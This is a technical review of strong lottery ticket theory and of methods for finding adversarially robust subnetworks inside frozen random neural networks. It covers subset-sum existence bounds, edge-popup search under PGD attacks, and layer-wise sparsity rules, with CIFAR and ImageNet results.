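Suppose the target network (the one to copy) multiplies an input $x$ by a positive weight $w$. Every number satisfies $a = \sigma(a) - \sigma(-a)$, so two hidden neurons can compute $wx$, one for positive $x$ and one for negative $x$. The first needs an incoming weight close to $w$ and an outgoing weight close to 1. The second needs weights close to $-w$ and $-1$. If the random network has enough hidden neurons, some will have weights this close by chance, and the mask removes the others.

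Copying even one weight this way takes many random neurons. The chance that both weights of a random neuron are within 0.01 of the right values can be as low as 1 in 40,000, so the proof requires about 212,000 candidates to find both neurons with 99% probability.

Repeating this for every weight gives the theorem. Take a target $f$ with $d$ inputs, $l$ layers and $n$ neurons per layer. The spectral norm of each weight matrix, the most it can stretch any vector, must be at most 1. No single weight may exceed $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to its layer. The random network has $2l$ layers, because each target layer needs an extra hidden layer, and its weights are uniformly random between $-1$ and 1. If it is wide enough, then with probability at least $1-q$ it has a subnetwork $g$ such that

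$$\sup_{\|x\| \le 1} |g(x) - f(x)| \le \tau$$

The supremum covers every input of length at most 1. The symbol $\tau$ stands for the copying error, to keep it apart from the attacker's limit $\epsilon$. Malach and colleagues state only that the required width is polynomial in $d$, $n$, $l$, $1/\tau$ and $\log(1/q)$. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, write out the number of neurons in each added layer, with $n$ now the largest layer width:

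$$n^2 \left\lceil \frac{64\, l^2 n^3}{\tau^2} \log \frac{2 n^2 l}{q} \right\rceil$$

This grows with the fifth power of the target's width and far exceeds the size of any network used in the experiments. But the subnetwork itself has only a constant factor more weights than the target.

### Adding up random weights

Malach and colleagues' construction discards nearly all the random weights because it needs individual ones that are right by themselves. But a neuron adds up its inputs, so several weights that are wrong individually can be right in total. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random weights include 0.61, −0.48 and 0.22. The closest of these is 0.22, which is off by 0.15. Keeping all three gives

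$$0.61 - 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.35$$

which is off by only 0.02. Three numbers have eight subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Each extra number doubles the count while barely widening the range of the sums, so the gaps between neighbouring sums shrink exponentially.

Choosing some of the numbers on a list so that they add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem. George Lueker proved in 1998 that, for $m$ uniformly random numbers between −1 and 1, it is enough to have

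$$m \ge C \log \frac{2}{\min(\tau, q)}$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant. With probability at least $1-q$, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is then within $\tau$ of some subset's sum. Matching a target with a single number takes on the order of $1/\tau$ candidates, so the saving is exponential.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, applied this to networks. The numbers to add are now products of an incoming and an outgoing weight, and they showed that Lueker's result still holds for such products. Their theorem keeps the condition that no layer has a spectral norm above 1 and drops the limit on single weights. The random network again has $2l$ layers. Between target layers of widths $n_{i-1}$ and $n_i$, the added layer needs

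$$C\, n_{i-1} \log \frac{n_{i-1}\, n_i\, l}{\min(\tau, q)}$$

neurons. With probability at least $1-q$, the error is then below $\tau$ for every input of length at most 1. The guarantee also covers all targets of the given shape at once, so a single random network contains a copy of each of them, under different masks. The random weights need not be exactly uniform. Any distribution with a uniform component will do, including the normal distribution.

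This cannot be improved much for networks of fixed depth. A network with $P$ weights has $2^P$ masks, so it contains at most $2^P$ different subnetworks. The number of $n \times n$ matrices distinguishable at accuracy $\tau$ grows roughly like $(1/\tau)^{n^2}$. For the subnetworks to cover all these matrices, $P$ must be at least on the order of $n^2 \log(1/\tau)$, which for a two-layer network means a width of about $n \log(1/\tau)$.

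Pensia and colleagues also tried the construction on MNIST. Their target was a trained two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons and 97.19% accuracy. For each of its 397,000 weights, they used a solver to search for a subset of random numbers whose sum was close to that weight. This took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, and the resulting network had the same accuracy as the original. The paper gives about 21 random numbers per weight, but its total of 3,725,871 is about 9.4 per weight. Perhaps the total counts only the numbers kept.

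Orseau and colleagues reached a logarithmic bound independently, by a construction that resembles writing a number in binary. They drew the random weights from a distribution with density proportional to $1/|w|$, which gives many small weights and few large ones. Each target weight is then a sum of pieces of decreasing size, each about two-thirds as large as the one before. The number of neurons they need in the added layer is

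$$\left\lceil 16k\Big(n_i n_{i-1} + \ln\frac{2lk}{q}\Big) \right\rceil, \qquad k = \log_{3/2} \frac{3 w_{\max}}{\tau_w}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight allowed in the target and $\tau_w$ is the accuracy needed on each weight to keep the whole network's error below $\tau$. For ten layers of 100 neurons, with $\tau$ and $q$ both 0.01, this comes to at most 630 neurons per target weight. The corresponding bound from Malach and colleagues' theorem is $2 \times 10^{15}$. The added layers are wider than those of Pensia and colleagues by roughly a factor of $n$, but the theorem also covers targets with spectral norms above 1. Without that condition, the figure of 630 rises to 2,450.

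### From a close copy to a robust one

None of these theorems is about adversarial inputs, but they bound the copying error at every input in a region at once, including perturbed inputs. A subnetwork that copies a robust network closely enough is therefore also robust in that region.

Let $f_k(x)$ be the target's score for class $k$ and $g_k(x)$ the subnetwork's. Take an image with correct label $y$, and let $B$ be the set of all altered images within the attacker's limit $\epsilon$. Suppose the target is robust on this image with some room to spare, so that its correct score beats every other score by more than a margin $\gamma$ throughout $B$:

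$$f_y(x) - f_k(x) > \gamma \quad \text{for all } x \in B \text{ and all } k \ne y$$

Suppose also that each of the subnetwork's scores is within $\gamma/2$ of the target's throughout $B$. In the worst case the correct score is too low by $\gamma/2$ and a wrong one is too high by $\gamma/2$. Then

$$g_y(x) - g_k(x) \ge \big(f_y(x) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\big) - \big(f_k(x) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\big) = f_y(x) - f_k(x) - \gamma > 0$$

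The subnetwork therefore classifies every image in $B$ correctly, so no attack within the limit can succeed. For example, if the target's scores for "cat" and "dog" are 2.0 and 1.3 at the worst point, and the copying error is at most 0.3, the subnetwork's score is at least 1.7 for "cat" and at most 1.6 for "dog".

The existence theorems directly imply that a random network should contain a robust subnetwork. Malach and colleagues use the same reasoning for unmodified data, in a separate result about removing whole neurons from a two-layer network. With labels of +1 and −1, an error of at most 1/2 cannot change the sign of the output. That result bounds the error only at the points of a finite dataset, so it would not help against an attacker, who picks points in between.

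The argument extends from one image to a whole test set. For each image where the target classifies all of $B$ correctly, the target's smallest margin over $B$ is positive, because the scores vary continuously and $B$ includes its boundary. If $\gamma$ is smaller than all of these margins, a wide enough random network contains a subnetwork whose robust accuracy on the test set is at least the target's. The guarantee is for true robust accuracy, which may be lower than the target's accuracy under PGD.

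The theorems cover inputs of length at most 1, and Pensia and colleagues' version limits the spectral norms too. Real images and trained networks meet neither condition, but rescaling gets around this. The networks in these theorems have no bias terms, so dividing the input or a layer's weights by a positive number divides every output by the same number and leaves the predicted class alone. If inputs have length up to $r$ and the layers have spectral norms $s_1, \dots, s_l$, all at least 1, the copying error must satisfy

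$$\tau \le \frac{\gamma}{2\, r\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_l}$$

The required $\tau$ can be tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so $r$ is about 55. With ten layers of spectral norm 10 and a margin of 0.1, $\tau$ would have to be about $10^{-13}$. Malach and colleagues' bound contains $1/\tau^2$, so the required width would be impractically large. Pensia and colleagues' bound depends only on the logarithm of $\tau$, so for layers of 100 neurons, the required width is less than three times what it would be at $\tau = 0.05$. The robustness argument therefore relies heavily on the subset-sum improvement.

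A random network that contains a copy of a robust classifier also contains copies of ordinary, fragile classifiers of the same shape, so there is no particular reason to expect a search for accuracy alone to find a robust mask. The theorems bound only the outputs, not their gradients, so a subnetwork could match a robust target closely and still have much rougher gradients. PGD might then overestimate its robustness.

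### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes, without proving, that a robust target network exists. Even the best CIFAR-10 networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained were far from fully robust, and a subnetwork that copies one of them is not guaranteed to be any more robust.

The target must also be much smaller than the random network. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the earlier results as showing that a random network with $P$ weights can imitate targets with about $P/\log_2(1/\tau)$ weights. With $\tau = 0.001$, a random network of ten million weights is guaranteed to contain copies of networks with about a million, up to a constant factor. Since robust accuracy tends to rise with size, the theorems don't imply that a random network contains a subnetwork as robust as the whole network would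 be after adversarial training. A robust scratch ticket could be somewhat less robust than that.

The 2020 theorems also do not cover all the networks used in practice. They apply to fully connected networks, although Natale and colleagues list later extensions to convolutional ones. Zhou and colleagues found that random weights worked best when they all had the same magnitude and differed only in sign. Pensia and colleagues' theorem does not apply to such weights, because they have no uniform component and their sums are whole multiples of one number.

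Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask. An algorithm that could do so for a random three-layer network would also find the best two-layer network for any data, which is known to be hard. This is a worst-case result, and it applies to ordinary training too. The existence proofs suggest training a target network and solving a subset-sum problem for each of its weights, as Pensia and colleagues did. Finding a robust ticket this way would require training the target adversarially first, which leaves little reason to want the ticket. Practical searches use gradient-based heuristics instead.

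Those heuristics often require the number of weights to keep in each layer, which the theorems don't provide. Christopherson and colleagues point out that even a three-layer network with 950 weights allows over 18 million combinations of layer densities.

### How sparse can the subnetwork be?

Most subsets of a list contain about half of its members, so a subset of candidates chosen only for its sum will tend to keep a large share of them. Natale and colleagues show that the subnetworks in proofs like that of Pensia and colleagues are as large as the random network, up to a constant factor. Malach and colleagues' subnetworks are very sparse, but only because their random networks are enormous.

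To fill in the range between these two extremes, Natale and colleagues asked what happens when the subset must have exactly $k$ members. They proved that $m$ candidates are enough to approximate a given target, with at least some fixed positive probability, if

$$m \ge C\, \frac{\log_2 (k/\tau)}{H_2(k/m)}, \qquad H_2(x) = -x \log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

The function $H_2$ measures the number of subsets of a given size. It equals 1 when the subset has half of the candidates and 0.29 when it has 5% of them. Ignoring the slow change in $\log_2 k$, using 5% of the candidates instead of 50% requires about 3.5 times as many candidates and gives a subset with about a third as many members. Making the guarantee hold for all targets at once, with high probability, requires a further logarithmic factor.

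High sparsity is therefore possible in principle, but it requires a larger random network. Some of the pruning can be random. *Partially Frozen Random Networks Contain Compact Strong Lottery Tickets* (2024) describes a theorem by Gadhikar and colleagues that strong tickets still exist when a random share of the weights is removed before the search begins, as long as enough candidates remain.

None of this predicts how sparse a ticket can be in a particular network, since the constants are unknown and the experiments use networks of fixed size. In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) removed 90.5% of the weights of an untrained Wide-ResNet50 and still got 88% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10.

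### Can compression create weak points?

A counterargument is that compressing a network makes it easier to attack. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose weight is concentrated in a few neurons or directions. Such networks are easy to compress because one can drop the rest, but the few that remain can strongly amplify a small perturbation.

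For example, suppose a layer has four inputs, four outputs and only four weights, all equal to 1. If each output has one weight, changing every input by 0.1 changes each output by 0.1. If all four weights feed the same output, that output changes by 0.4. The arrangement of the weights alone makes the second layer four times as sensitive to the worst perturbation.

Barsbey and colleagues' theorem generalizes this to a layer with an $h \times h$ weight matrix $W$:

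$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h k_r} + h\epsilon_r}{k_\nu} \cdot \|W\|_F$$

The left side is the most the layer can amplify a perturbation whose entries are each limited in size. On the right, $\|W\|_F$ is the overall size of the weights, $k_\nu$ is the number of dominant rows (one row per neuron), and $k_r$ is the number of dominant weights within each row. The terms $\epsilon_\nu$ and $\epsilon_r$ measure what lies outside the dominant parts, and $\beta_\nu$ measures how unequal the dominant rows are. The bound rises when there are fewer dominant rows and falls when the rows are sparser.

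Masking individual weights mostly does the second of these. Suppose a mask keeps a random 5% of the weights in a wide layer. The rows still have similar totals, so $k_\nu$ is about $h$, while $k_r$ falls to about $0.05h$. For the same overall size and the same inequality between rows, the bound drops to $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ of its value for the dense layer. Removing weights without rescaling the others also reduces the overall size. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' argument that sparsity lowers the upper bound on a network's sensitivity, though neither argument shows that the sensitivity itself falls.

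A learned mask isn't random, however, and could disconnect most neurons while leaving a few well connected. Barsbey and colleagues argue that concentrating the weights makes a network vulnerable however the concentration arises, which would include a mask like that. Their experiments are fairly persuasive about trained networks. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, penalties that concentrated the weights in fewer filters lowered robust accuracy, even under adversarial training. Concentration also made fully connected networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, where one perturbation works on many images. Making the weights larger lowered robustness too, but didn't increase vulnerability to universal examples.

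These experiments all train the weights, so they don't show whether the same is true of frozen weights. Measuring the row totals and singular values of learned robust masks would test this directly. A result by Feng and colleagues (2025), cited by Barsbey and colleagues, may be closer to the case of individual masks. It indicates that moderate sparsity can improve robustness, but that extreme sparsity makes the weight matrices ill-conditioned (much more sensitive in some directions than in others) and the network fragile again.

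The objection cannot rule out the subnetworks in the existence proofs, because they match a robust target's outputs at every relevant input, whatever the norms of their individual layers. It is stronger against masks that remove whole neurons, and the existence theory is also weaker for these masks. Malach and colleagues show that pruning neurons from a random two-layer network is equivalent to training only its last layer, and networks trained this way cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron.

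## Searching for a robust mask over frozen random weights

The existence theorems don't show how to find a robust mask in practice. Fu and colleagues search for one by running edge-popup, which Ramanujan and colleagues developed for natural accuracy, on attacked images. They hold the random weights $\theta$ fixed and minimize the average worst-case loss $R(m, \theta)$ over masks $m$ that keep at most $k$ weights.

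### Why the best mask changes under attack

A linear classifier with four weights is small enough to solve by hand. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and predicts the label +1 if the total is positive. Suppose the correct label is +1, so the total is the margin by which the classifier is right, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.25.

| Input | Weight | Contribution to the clean margin | Contribution in the worst case |
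|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | +1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.35 |

The attacker moves each input against the sign of its weight, which lowers every contribution by 0.25. For any masked linear classifier and a correct label of +1, the worst-case margin is

$$\sum_i m_i\big(w_i x_i - \epsilon |w_i|\big)$$

The mask with the largest clean margin keeps the first three weights, giving a clean margin of 1.4 and a worst-case margin of 0.65. The most robust mask keeps only the first and third, which lowers the clean margin to 1.2 but raises the worst-case margin to 0.70. The second weight adds to the clean margin, but the attacker can raise the input value it multiplies from −0.2 to 0.05, which makes its contribution negative.

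Under attack, a weight is worth keeping only if it contributes more than the attacker can take away through it. This gives some reason to expect robust masks to be sparser than masks chosen for natural accuracy. In a deep network, how useful a weight is depends on all the others, so no simple formula gives the best mask, and it has to be found by search.

### Scores and straight-through estimation

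The search gives every weight an adjustable number called a score. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random weights, freeze them, and give each one a random initial score.
2. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores and mask out the rest. Fu and colleagues keep the same share in every layer.
3. Run PGD-7 against the masked network to get a batch of attacked images.
4. Compute the loss on those images and adjust all the scores to lower it, including the scores of weights that the mask currently removes.
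5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The mask at the end defines the robust scratch ticket.

The difficulty in step 4 is that the loss's true gradient with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere. A small change to one score usually doesn't change the ranking, so the mask and the loss stay the same. Straight-through estimation gets around this by computing the network's output with the real mask, then computing the gradient as if each mask entry equaled its score.

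Take a weight $w_{uv}$ that connects neuron $u$ to neuron $v$. Let $Z_u$ be the output of $u$, $I_v$ the total input to $v$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The update is

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{uv} Z_u$$

The product $w_{uv}Z_u$ is the signal that the weight carries to $v$, or would carry if the mask kept the weight. The score rises when adding that signal would lower the loss. The search also updates the scores of removed weights, so a weight it dropped early can come back.

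This approximation affects only the scores. The mask stays fixed while PGD runs, so the masked network is an ordinary function of its input and the attack can use exact gradients. Liu, Zhao and colleagues make this point about their own version of the search in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks* (2022). If a subnetwork's gradients do make an attack less effective, the straight-through step is not the cause.

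Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when an update swaps some weights in one layer for others, the loss on the current batch goes down if the rest of the network stays fixed. The proof assumes a smooth loss and a small change in the layer's output. In the adversarial version, the proof covers only the attacked images that PGD computed before the swap. The attacker can respond to the new mask, so the worst-case loss may still go up.

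This can happen even in the four-weight example. Suppose the search must keep exactly two weights and currently has the best pair, the first and third. Neither uses the second input, so PGD has no gradient there and leaves that input near −0.2 on average. The update therefore credits the second weight with 0.20 and the third, whose input is under attack, with only 0.05. The second weight's score rises faster, and it eventually replaces the third in the mask. On the old attacked input, the margin rises from 0.70 to 0.85, as the theorem guarantees. Then PGD attacks the second input as well, and the margin falls to 0.60. The third weight now looks better, so the search swaps back. With these numbers, it alternates between the two masks indefinitely.

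The problem should be milder in a real network. Each pixel feeds into many kept weights, so the attack perturbs that pixel whether or not the mask keeps any particular weight. But the theorem does not guarantee that the search for a robust mask makes steady progress.

### What the search costs

The search changes no weights, but it is still a long optimization. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Fu and colleagues adjusted the scores for 160 epochs with PGD-7, in batches of 256 images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this comes to about 31,000 updates. Each update takes seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the scores, which makes about 250,000 gradient computations in total. Gilles estimates that an $n$-step attack multiplies the computation needed for training by about $n+2$, so the search would take as much computation as about 1,440 epochs of ordinary training.

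ImageNet has larger images and many more of them, so Fu and colleagues used an attack there that needs less compute. They ran 100 epochs with FGSM-RS, which takes a single gradient step from a random starting point within the perturbation limit. On the CIFAR datasets, Liu and colleagues ran 400 epochs with PGD-10, which takes ten steps.

The search also adjusts as many quantities as ordinary training does, since every weight has a score. But a score only determines whether its weight is kept or removed, while training can give the weight any value.

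Data can also influence a "random" network through its normalization layers, which rescale the signals between layers to a standard mean and spread. In Liu and colleagues' networks, these layers have no trainable parameters but keep running statistics of the signals they receive. The final subnetwork consists of random weights, a learned mask and these statistics.

### Initializations, sparsity patterns and inner attacks

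Fu and colleagues used a ResNet18 to test how much their result depends on three choices in the search, measuring robust accuracy under PGD-20 at $\epsilon = 8$.

They first compared four ways of drawing the random weights. Two use a normal distribution and one uses a uniform distribution. The fourth, the signed Kaiming constant, gives every weight in a layer the same magnitude and a random sign. If each neuron in the layer has $n$ inputs, the weights are $\pm\sqrt{2/n}$, a size chosen to keep signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the network. The search found robust subnetworks with all four, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The signed constant gave the highest robust and natural accuracy at every remaining ratio.

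Ramanujan and colleagues had found that signed constant weights also gave the best natural accuracy, reaching 68.6% on ImageNet with 30% of a random ResNet-50's weights kept, compared with 61.7% for normally distributed weights. Pensia and colleagues' subset-sum theorem doesn't cover this initialization or Zhou and colleagues' constant weights, so something else must explain why it works so well.

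The second test restricted which weights the mask may remove together. A convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each pair of input and output channels. The grid is usually three by three. Fu and colleagues compared masks that remove individual weights, rows of a kernel, whole kernels, or whole channels. Removing rows or kernels still gave robust subnetworks, though they were less robust than those found by removing individual weights. Removing channels gave no subnetworks with decent robustness.

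Fu and colleagues explain the failure of structured masks by arguing that a whole block of random weights is less likely than a single weight to happen to extract a useful and robust feature. There are also far fewer structured masks to choose from. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 kernels has $2^{36{,}864}$ possible masks over its 36,864 individual weights, but $2^{4{,}096}$ over kernels and only $2^{64}$ over input channels. The failure is also consistent with Malach and colleagues' finding that pruning whole neurons from a random network is much less powerful than pruning weights. Fu and colleagues suggest that an initialization designed for structured masks might do better.

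In the third test, Fu and colleagues replaced PGD-7 in the inner loop with either the plain fast gradient sign method or FGSM-RS. Both one-step attacks still led to robust subnetworks, but PGD-7 gave better ones at the same remaining ratios. They infer that a stronger inner attack might produce subnetworks more robust than any they report.

Liu and colleagues' results support the first part of this under AutoAttack. They ran their search once with PGD-10 and once with a one-step attack that needs less compute and starts from each image's perturbation in the previous epoch. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 45.06% with PGD-10 and 40.77% with the one-step attack, while natural accuracy was 76.59% and 81.63%. The difference in robust accuracy was larger for a ResNet18 (39.65% and 30.86%) and very small on CIFAR-100 at $\epsilon = 4$ (34.83% and 34.45%).

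### Dividing the weights between layers

Keeping the same share of weights in every layer leaves the small layers with too few, as it did in Wang and colleagues' layer-wise pruning. In the 34-layer residual network that Liu and colleagues used, the first layer keeps only 17 of its 1,728 weights at 99% sparsity. This limits what the network can compute and makes the search unstable, because swapping one weight out of 17 changes the output a lot. Liu and colleagues expect the instability to be worse under attack, since gradients vary more between attacked batches than between clean ones.

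The opposite rule is to keep the same *number* of weights in every layer, and to leave a layer unpruned if it has fewer than that. Liu and colleagues show that each rule is optimal for something. Equal shares come close to maximizing the number of possible masks. Equal numbers maximize an upper bound on the number of paths from the network's input to its output. Their own rule is a compromise between the two. If layer $i$ has $n_i$ weights, the number it keeps is

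$$m_i = c\, n_i^{\,p}$$

where $p$ is between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ is the same for every layer, and its value makes the $m_i$ add up to the total number of weights to keep. Setting $p = 1$ gives equal shares and $p = 0$ gives equal numbers. For the 34-layer network at 99% sparsity, $p = 0.1$ leaves the first layer whole, while the largest layers, with 2.36 million weights each, keep about 7,300 instead of 23,600.

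The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, under AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 8$.

| Rule | 50% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed | 99.8% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0$ (equal numbers) | 2.16 | 6.86 | 23.01 | 41.61 | 44.60 | 34.97 |
| $p = 0.1$ | 4.35 | 15.03 | 28.12 | 42.65 | 44.88 | 33.09 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 9.21 | 32.70 | 42.84 | 43.62 | 42.45 | 30.08 |
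| $p = 1$ (equal shares) | 42.85 | 43.23 | 42.13 | 41.12 | 34.57 | 20.56 |

At 99% sparsity, changing $p$ from 1 to 0.1 raises robust accuracy from 34.57% to 44.88%. At 50% sparsity, the same change severely lowers robust accuracy, because a small $p$ then leaves more than half of the layers unpruned. An unpruned layer keeps all of its frozen random weights, and Liu and colleagues describe the effect as a large amount of noise. The best $p$ therefore depends on the sparsity. They chose 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and it also worked well on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

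Liu and colleagues also ran Fu and colleagues' method on the same network at 99% sparsity. It scored 34.95%, about ten points below the best result from their own search, 45.06%. With equal shares, their search scored 34.57%, so the division of weights between layers could account for nearly all of the gap.

### Weights of +1 and −1, and a last normalization layer

Liu and colleagues also set every random weight to +1 or −1, which removes the multiplications from the convolutional and fully connected layers and reduces the memory needed to store the network. Fu and colleagues' signed constant weights already have a single magnitude in each layer, so the two schemes differ only by one scale factor per layer. The normalization after each convolutional layer cancels that factor.

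The last layer's outputs go straight into the loss, so nothing cancels the change in scale there. If that layer has 512 inputs, replacing the signed constant with ±1 can multiply the outputs by 16. The predicted class stays the same, but the loss turns outputs into probabilities with an exponential function, so large outputs produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The gradient then almost vanishes for images the network classifies correctly and becomes very large for those it gets wrong. Large outputs can also make gradient-based attacks less effective. Liu and colleagues fix the optimization problem by adding another normalization layer just before the loss to divide the outputs by their typical spread.

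They tested this layer at 99% sparsity with $p = 0.1$, drawing the initial scores uniformly from $-a$ to $a$.

| Robust accuracy (%) | $a = 0.001$ | $a = 0.01$ | $a = 0.1$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the last normalization layer | 33.08 | 39.96 | 41.01 | 31.04 |
| With the last normalization layer | 45.06 | 44.88 | 44.63 | 44.41 |

The layer adds 4 to 13 points and makes the result nearly independent of the initial scores. It also raises robust accuracy with signed constant weights from 39.62% to 45.01% for the same $p$.

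The independence from initial scores doesn't extend to other values of $p$. With $p = 1$ and the last normalization layer in place, ±1 weights gave 30.62% and signed constant weights gave 39.32%. The weights are an unlikely cause of this gap, because with normalization after every layer their scale should affect neither the predictions nor the score updates. The different initial scores used in the two runs probably explain more of it. Changing $a$ from 0.001 to 0.01 raised the ±1 result from 30.62% to 34.57%.

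The gain from changing the division between layers varies with the weights and initial scores used. Moving from $p = 1$ to $p = 0.1$ gains 10.3 points with ±1 weights and $a = 0.01$, but only 5.7 points with signed constant weights and their usual initial scores. Liu and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

### Does robustness favour sparser masks?

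Ramanujan and colleagues found that natural accuracy peaked when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. They attributed this to the number of possible masks, which is largest at 50% sparsity. When the mask keeps close to 100% of the weights, the subnetwork is nearly the whole random network, so its predictions are random.

Liu and colleagues got their best robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, which they interpret as a real difference between robustness and natural accuracy. They cite earlier work suggesting that adversarial training encourages sparse convolutional kernels. The linear example gives a similar reason, since each additional weight gives the attacker another way to exploit the model. Fu and colleagues also got good results with as little as 5% of the weights, and their subnetworks got worse once more than about 60% remained.

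The evidence that robustness favours sparser masks is weaker than the contrast between 50% and 99% suggests. Ramanujan and colleagues kept the same fraction of weights in every layer. When Liu and colleagues do the same, their robust accuracy peaks at 80% sparsity, only 0.4 points above its value at 50%. The peak moves to 99% when the weights are divided differently among the layers, which also helps natural accuracy. In a search on clean images at 99% sparsity, Liu and colleagues got 89.03% natural accuracy with $p = 1$ and 93.99% with $p = 0.1$, so very sparse masks can evidently work well even when the search includes no attack. To show that robustness favours sparser masks, one would have to run the clean search over the same range of sparsities and values of $p$.

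### What the learned masks look like

Liu and colleagues' search picks weights individually, but the masks it produces have considerable structure. In a layer with 256 input and 256 output channels at 99% sparsity, they found most of the surviving weights in a few channels, while about 40% of the channels were empty. In two consecutive layers of the same block, the empty output channels of the first matched the empty input channels of the second, so the mask had in effect deleted whole neurons.

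In 500 simulations of random masks with the same sparsity, Liu and colleagues found the surviving weights spread much more evenly over the channels than in the learned masks. They calculate that even one empty channel would be extremely unlikely in a random mask. With 1% of the weights kept at random, a layer of this size should also have about eight kernels with three surviving weights and almost certainly none with five or more, whereas the learned masks had many kernels with more than three and a few with all nine.

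The update rule for the scores probably explains this. Once the mask has removed every weight leading into a channel, the channel's output is zero, so $Z_u = 0$ and the scores of the weights leading out of it get no gradient. Liu and colleagues also apply weight decay, which shrinks every score slightly at each update, so these scores fall until other weights' scores overtake them. Likewise, a channel with no outgoing weights can't affect the loss, so the scores of its incoming weights get no gradient either. A channel that empties on one side would therefore tend to empty on the other and stay empty.

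If that is right, the structure comes from edge-popup more than from robustness. Liu and colleagues found the same patterns when they searched on clean images.

Barsbey and colleagues argue that concentrating a network's weights in a few neurons makes it easier to attack. The masks concentrate weights this way, yet the subnetworks reached about 45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Concentration may still make them somewhat less robust, and a search that penalized it could show whether it does.

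Liu and colleagues see a chance here for structured pruning, but Fu and colleagues' failure with channel-wise masks suggests that removing channels is not enough by itself. In Liu and colleagues' subnetworks, the search emptied some channels but did most of its selection among individual weights in the channels that remained. A mixed approach would delete the empty channels after the search and keep the sparse pattern inside the others.

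### Newer ways to search

Three newer methods replace parts of edge-popup. Each could in principle run on attacked images, but their developers evaluated them only on unmodified inputs.

Like Liu and colleagues, Christopherson and colleagues address how many weights to keep in each layer. They ran edge-popup on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with many densities, some the same for all layers and some not. Accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%. Their method, double-scoring, gives each layer a second list of scores, as long as the first but not attached to any weights. The search ranks both lists together and keeps the top half. Suppose four weights have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the four extra scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The top four are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so the mask keeps the first two weights. If the other two weights had scored high enough, the mask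 would have kept them too. The scores therefore determine each layer's density, and nobody has to choose it.

The extra scores never get a gradient and serve only as a threshold. Freezing them lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. In a version where the user requests an overall sparsity, double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy at a requested 90%, compared with 77.7% for edge-popup, but it had removed only 81.3% of the weights. When it removed 90%, its accuracy was 78.0%, so at that sparsity the method avoids a search over densities but gains very little accuracy. It would be easy to combine with PGD because it changes only how scores become a mask.

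Tsayag and Lindenbaum do away with straight-through estimation. Each weight has a gate

$$z = \max\big(0, \min(1, \mu + \xi)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is learned and $\xi$ is fresh random noise at each step. The gate changes smoothly with $\mu$ between 0 and 1, so the search can use true gradients. A penalty on the expected number of open gates, $\sum \Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, pushes weights out of the network. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. At the end, the mask keeps the weights with positive $\mu$. The user sets the strength of the penalty, and the sparsity of each layer follows from it.

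With this method, a ResNet50 with random weights reached 83.1% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91.5% sparsity, and a vision transformer reached 76% at 90% sparsity. An adversarial version would have two complications. The noise changes the network from step to step, so PGD would need to either hold the noise fixed or average over it. Gates can also be partly open during the search but must be fully open or closed in the final mask, so the network attacked during the search would differ somewhat from the final one.

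*Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues, 2025) searches for masks without gradients. The algorithm maintains a population of 100 masks, and in each generation it combines pairs of good masks, flips random entries, and adds new random masks. It selects for accuracy first and sparsity second, so it needs no target sparsity. A final pass removes any weight that can be dropped without reducing accuracy. The method beat edge-popup on simple two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs. With more classes, selecting for accuracy worked less well, and the method had to select for low loss instead.

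In those comparisons, edge-popup did no better than chance on a dataset of two concentric rings of points when it used signed constant or normally distributed weights. It worked with uniform weights and random biases (constants added to each neuron's input). Schönberger and colleagues do not identify the cause, but missing biases could explain the failure. A ReLU network without biases gives the same class to an input and to any positive multiple of it, so it cannot separate the inner ring from the outer one. The result is therefore not evidence against signed constant weights on images.

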